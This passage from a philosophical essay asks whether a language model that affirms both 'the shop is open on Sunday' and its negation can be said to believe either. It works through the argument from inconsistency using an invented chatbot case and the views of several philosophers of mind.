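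Models are sensitive to some of what assertion requires. In the study of Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues also had Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and add "but I don't believe that". The models accepted this more often than when she asserted the same words, by 40 percentage points with reasoning off and 53 with it on. But when asked what they could say in various situations, and separately what situation a speaker might be in, the models gave inconsistent answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Similarly, a model might have learned that nobody should assert both p and not-p, but this might not have much effect on its own answers.

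### The argument from inconsistency

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model affirms p and affirms not-p.
2. So it does not understand not-p.
3. So it does not understand p.
4. So it does not believe p.

The first two lines are in tension. If the model doesn't understand not-p, it has hardly affirmed not-p, any more than a tourist who nods at a Polish question he doesn't understand has affirmed its content. Line 1 should therefore be only the claim that the model answers "yes" to a sentence that expresses p and to one that expresses not-p. This change helps the argument, which then requires only quasi-assertion.

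To get from line 1 to line 2, we have to rule out other explanations for the two answers, as Ruth's neighbour had to do with her. The model may have picked one answer by chance, interpreted a negated question differently, or tended to say "yes" whatever the question was. If Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply is correct and each conversation produces a separate agent, no single agent has said "yes" to both sentences, and there is no more to explain than when Ruth and her husband disagree. Even if the two answers do show some failure of understanding, they are symmetrical, so they don't show that the model fails to understand not-p rather than p.

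Better evidence would come from asking the model about many subjects, in several wordings, and describing the facts each time so that ignorance could not explain its errors. A model that treated "not open" as "open" throughout would plausibly have failed to understand "not".

The step from line 2 to line 3 uses the negation requirement in reverse, so whether it holds depends on what "understands not-p" means.

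| Reading | What would show that the model does not understand not-p | Does it follow that it does not understand p? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | When told about a shop's Sundays, it can't tell whether the shop is open or not | Yes, for ordinary matters such as shops |
| Operator | It can't work out what would follow if the shop were not open | No, since it may be like the child with "full" and "empty" |
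| Reflective | It has no idea that an answer might be false | No, since the same may be true of many children who can talk |
| Conditional | It has a concept of negation but can't understand this particular negation | Yes |

On the discrimination reading, the step is sound but unnecessary. If a model can't tell cases in which the shop is open from other cases, we can conclude that it doesn't understand p without mentioning negation. The step is also unnecessary on the conditional reading. A model that uses "not" correctly everywhere else, but can't understand that the bond market is not open on Sunday, presumably doesn't understand something about bond markets. The conditional requirement doesn't apply to a model that has no concept of negation.

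Requiring a model to understand negation would make a difference on the operator and reflective readings, because a model might fail those tests and still sort open shops from the rest. But those two readings lack a good argument. Anyone who relies on them to defend the requirement must also accept that the child with the cups does not understand that her cup is full.

The step from line 3 to line 4 is the safest, provided that "does not understand" means a nearly complete failure to understand. Burge's patient could hold a belief with only a partial understanding, whereas Mrs T had lost nearly all of her understanding, and her belief with it. Reaching line 4 therefore requires evidence that the model understands about as little as Mrs T did. Two inconsistent answers are far from enough, since Ruth could have given them.

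Even if every step succeeded, the conclusion would cover only one proposition. A model that has no beliefs about the bond market might still have many about bread.

### A constructed case

In this invented case, developers have fine-tuned a chatbot to give true answers, and its training text mentioned a large shop. Ruth's neighbour asks it in one conversation whether the sentence "The shop is open on Sunday" is true, and in another whether "The shop is not open on Sunday" is true. It answers "yes" both times, and does so again when he repeats each question in twenty new conversations. He then pastes one answer to each question into a new conversation, and the chatbot replies that they can't both be right and that the shop is open. Finally, he gives it access to an ordering service and asks for the freshest possible bread for Sunday lunch. It reserves a loaf for him to collect from the shop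 on Sunday morning.

The repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation. The correction is evidence that the model understands "not", because if it had taken "not open" to mean "open" it would have found nothing to correct. But some models may withdraw an answer whenever a user seems to doubt it. The neighbour should therefore also paste in two compatible answers to see whether the model wrongly finds a conflict, and vary which answer comes first.

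*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model that takes no actions says two contradictory things, it isn't obvious which to treat as its belief. The reservation helps because here the model has acted on one of them. But it may have chosen Sunday only because the neighbour mentioned Sunday lunch, so he should tell it in another conversation that the shop no longer opens on Sundays and see whether it orders the bread for Saturday instead.

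If all these checks go well, the most likely explanation is that the model leans towards "yes" when asked about the negated sentence on its own. Line 2 of the argument is then unsupported, so the argument doesn't reach its conclusion. The theories of belief still imply different things about what the model believes.

For Dennett, the model believes that the shop is open if attributing that belief is the best way to predict what it does. The attribution fits the first answer, the correction and the reservation, but not the answer about the negated sentence. Davidson would have agreed that the best interpretation treats that answer as a slip. But he also required a believer to have the idea of a mistaken belief, and saying "they can't both be right" is weak evidence that the model has this idea if it has merely learned a rule about sentences. He also thought that a believer must communicate,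 and whether a chatbot really does is part of what is in dispute.

Schwitzgebel would probably call this another in-between case. The model is disposed to say that the shop is open, to plan accordingly and to drop the opposite claim when the two conflict. But it is not disposed to reject the claim that the shop is not open when that claim appears alone, and it may be unable to feel surprise at a locked door.

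On Fodor and Mandelbaum's view, we have to examine the model's internal representations to tell what it believes. If one stored representation leads to both the first answer and the reservation, and the other "yes" comes from a bias late in producing the output, the model has one belief. If it has stored two opposite representations and uses each in different tasks, it has two. A researcher could try to tell which is the case with the test of use, by shifting the representation of "The shop is open on Sunday" towards false and seeing whether the reservation changes. Goldstein and Levinstein expect such theories to be easier to apply to models than interpretationist ones, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states but rather little evidence from its behaviour.

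Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model has high credence in both propositions, which is irrational. On their view, whether a model has beliefs depends on its training, so the same answers would not express beliefs if developers had only pre-trained the model. The contradiction bears only on how rational a model with beliefs is.

Shanahan would presumably be more comfortable saying the model "believes" something when it is ordering bread than when it is only chatting, and more comfortable still if it could check the shop's website on Saturday night and cancel the reservation.

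One could also say, following Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply, that the conversations involve different agents. One believes that the shop is open, another believes that it is not, and a third reads their answers and agrees with the first. This way of talking is sometimes useful. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degree of belief can shift considerably while it reasons, so two conversations that began alike may end with different beliefs. But the neighbour got the same pair of answers twenty times. A tendency in the underlying model explains why every agent asked the negated question agreed with it, while positing a new agent for each conversation does not.

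### Passing every test of negation

Consistency does not establish belief either. A program could store a list of shops, with a 1 beside those that open on Sunday and a 0 beside the rest. When someone types a shop's name and "open", it prints "yes" for a 1 and "no" for a 0, reversing the answer once for each "not" they add. This program never contradicts itself and correctly handles five negations in a row, which most people cannot do, but nobody would say that it believes anything about shops.

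A programmer could also make the program print probabilities and advice about bets, all calculated from one number per shop. That number would predict the program's outputs better than Smolin and Wilder's number did for any model. An interpretationist can reply that we don't need to mention belief to predict such a simple program, but we do to predict a model that can plan a week's errands. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the range of things the model can do, not on how it handles negation.

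A speaker can also be consistent about something she does not believe. In one of Shanahan's examples, a model says that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire after the ring was destroyed. The model may also deny, every time, that Frodo did not return. A reader of Tolkien would give the same answers and understand both sentences perfectly without believing that Frodo ever existed. For the same reason, a model that had learned only to predict a large and perfectly consistent body of text could pass every test of negation, whether or not the text was true.

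If the shop's chatbot had answered "yes" and then "no", the neighbour would have one less thing to explain, but he still would not know whether it believed that the shop was open. To find out, he would have to wait for the shop to change its hours, give the chatbot a chance to learn of the change, and see what it did about the bread.
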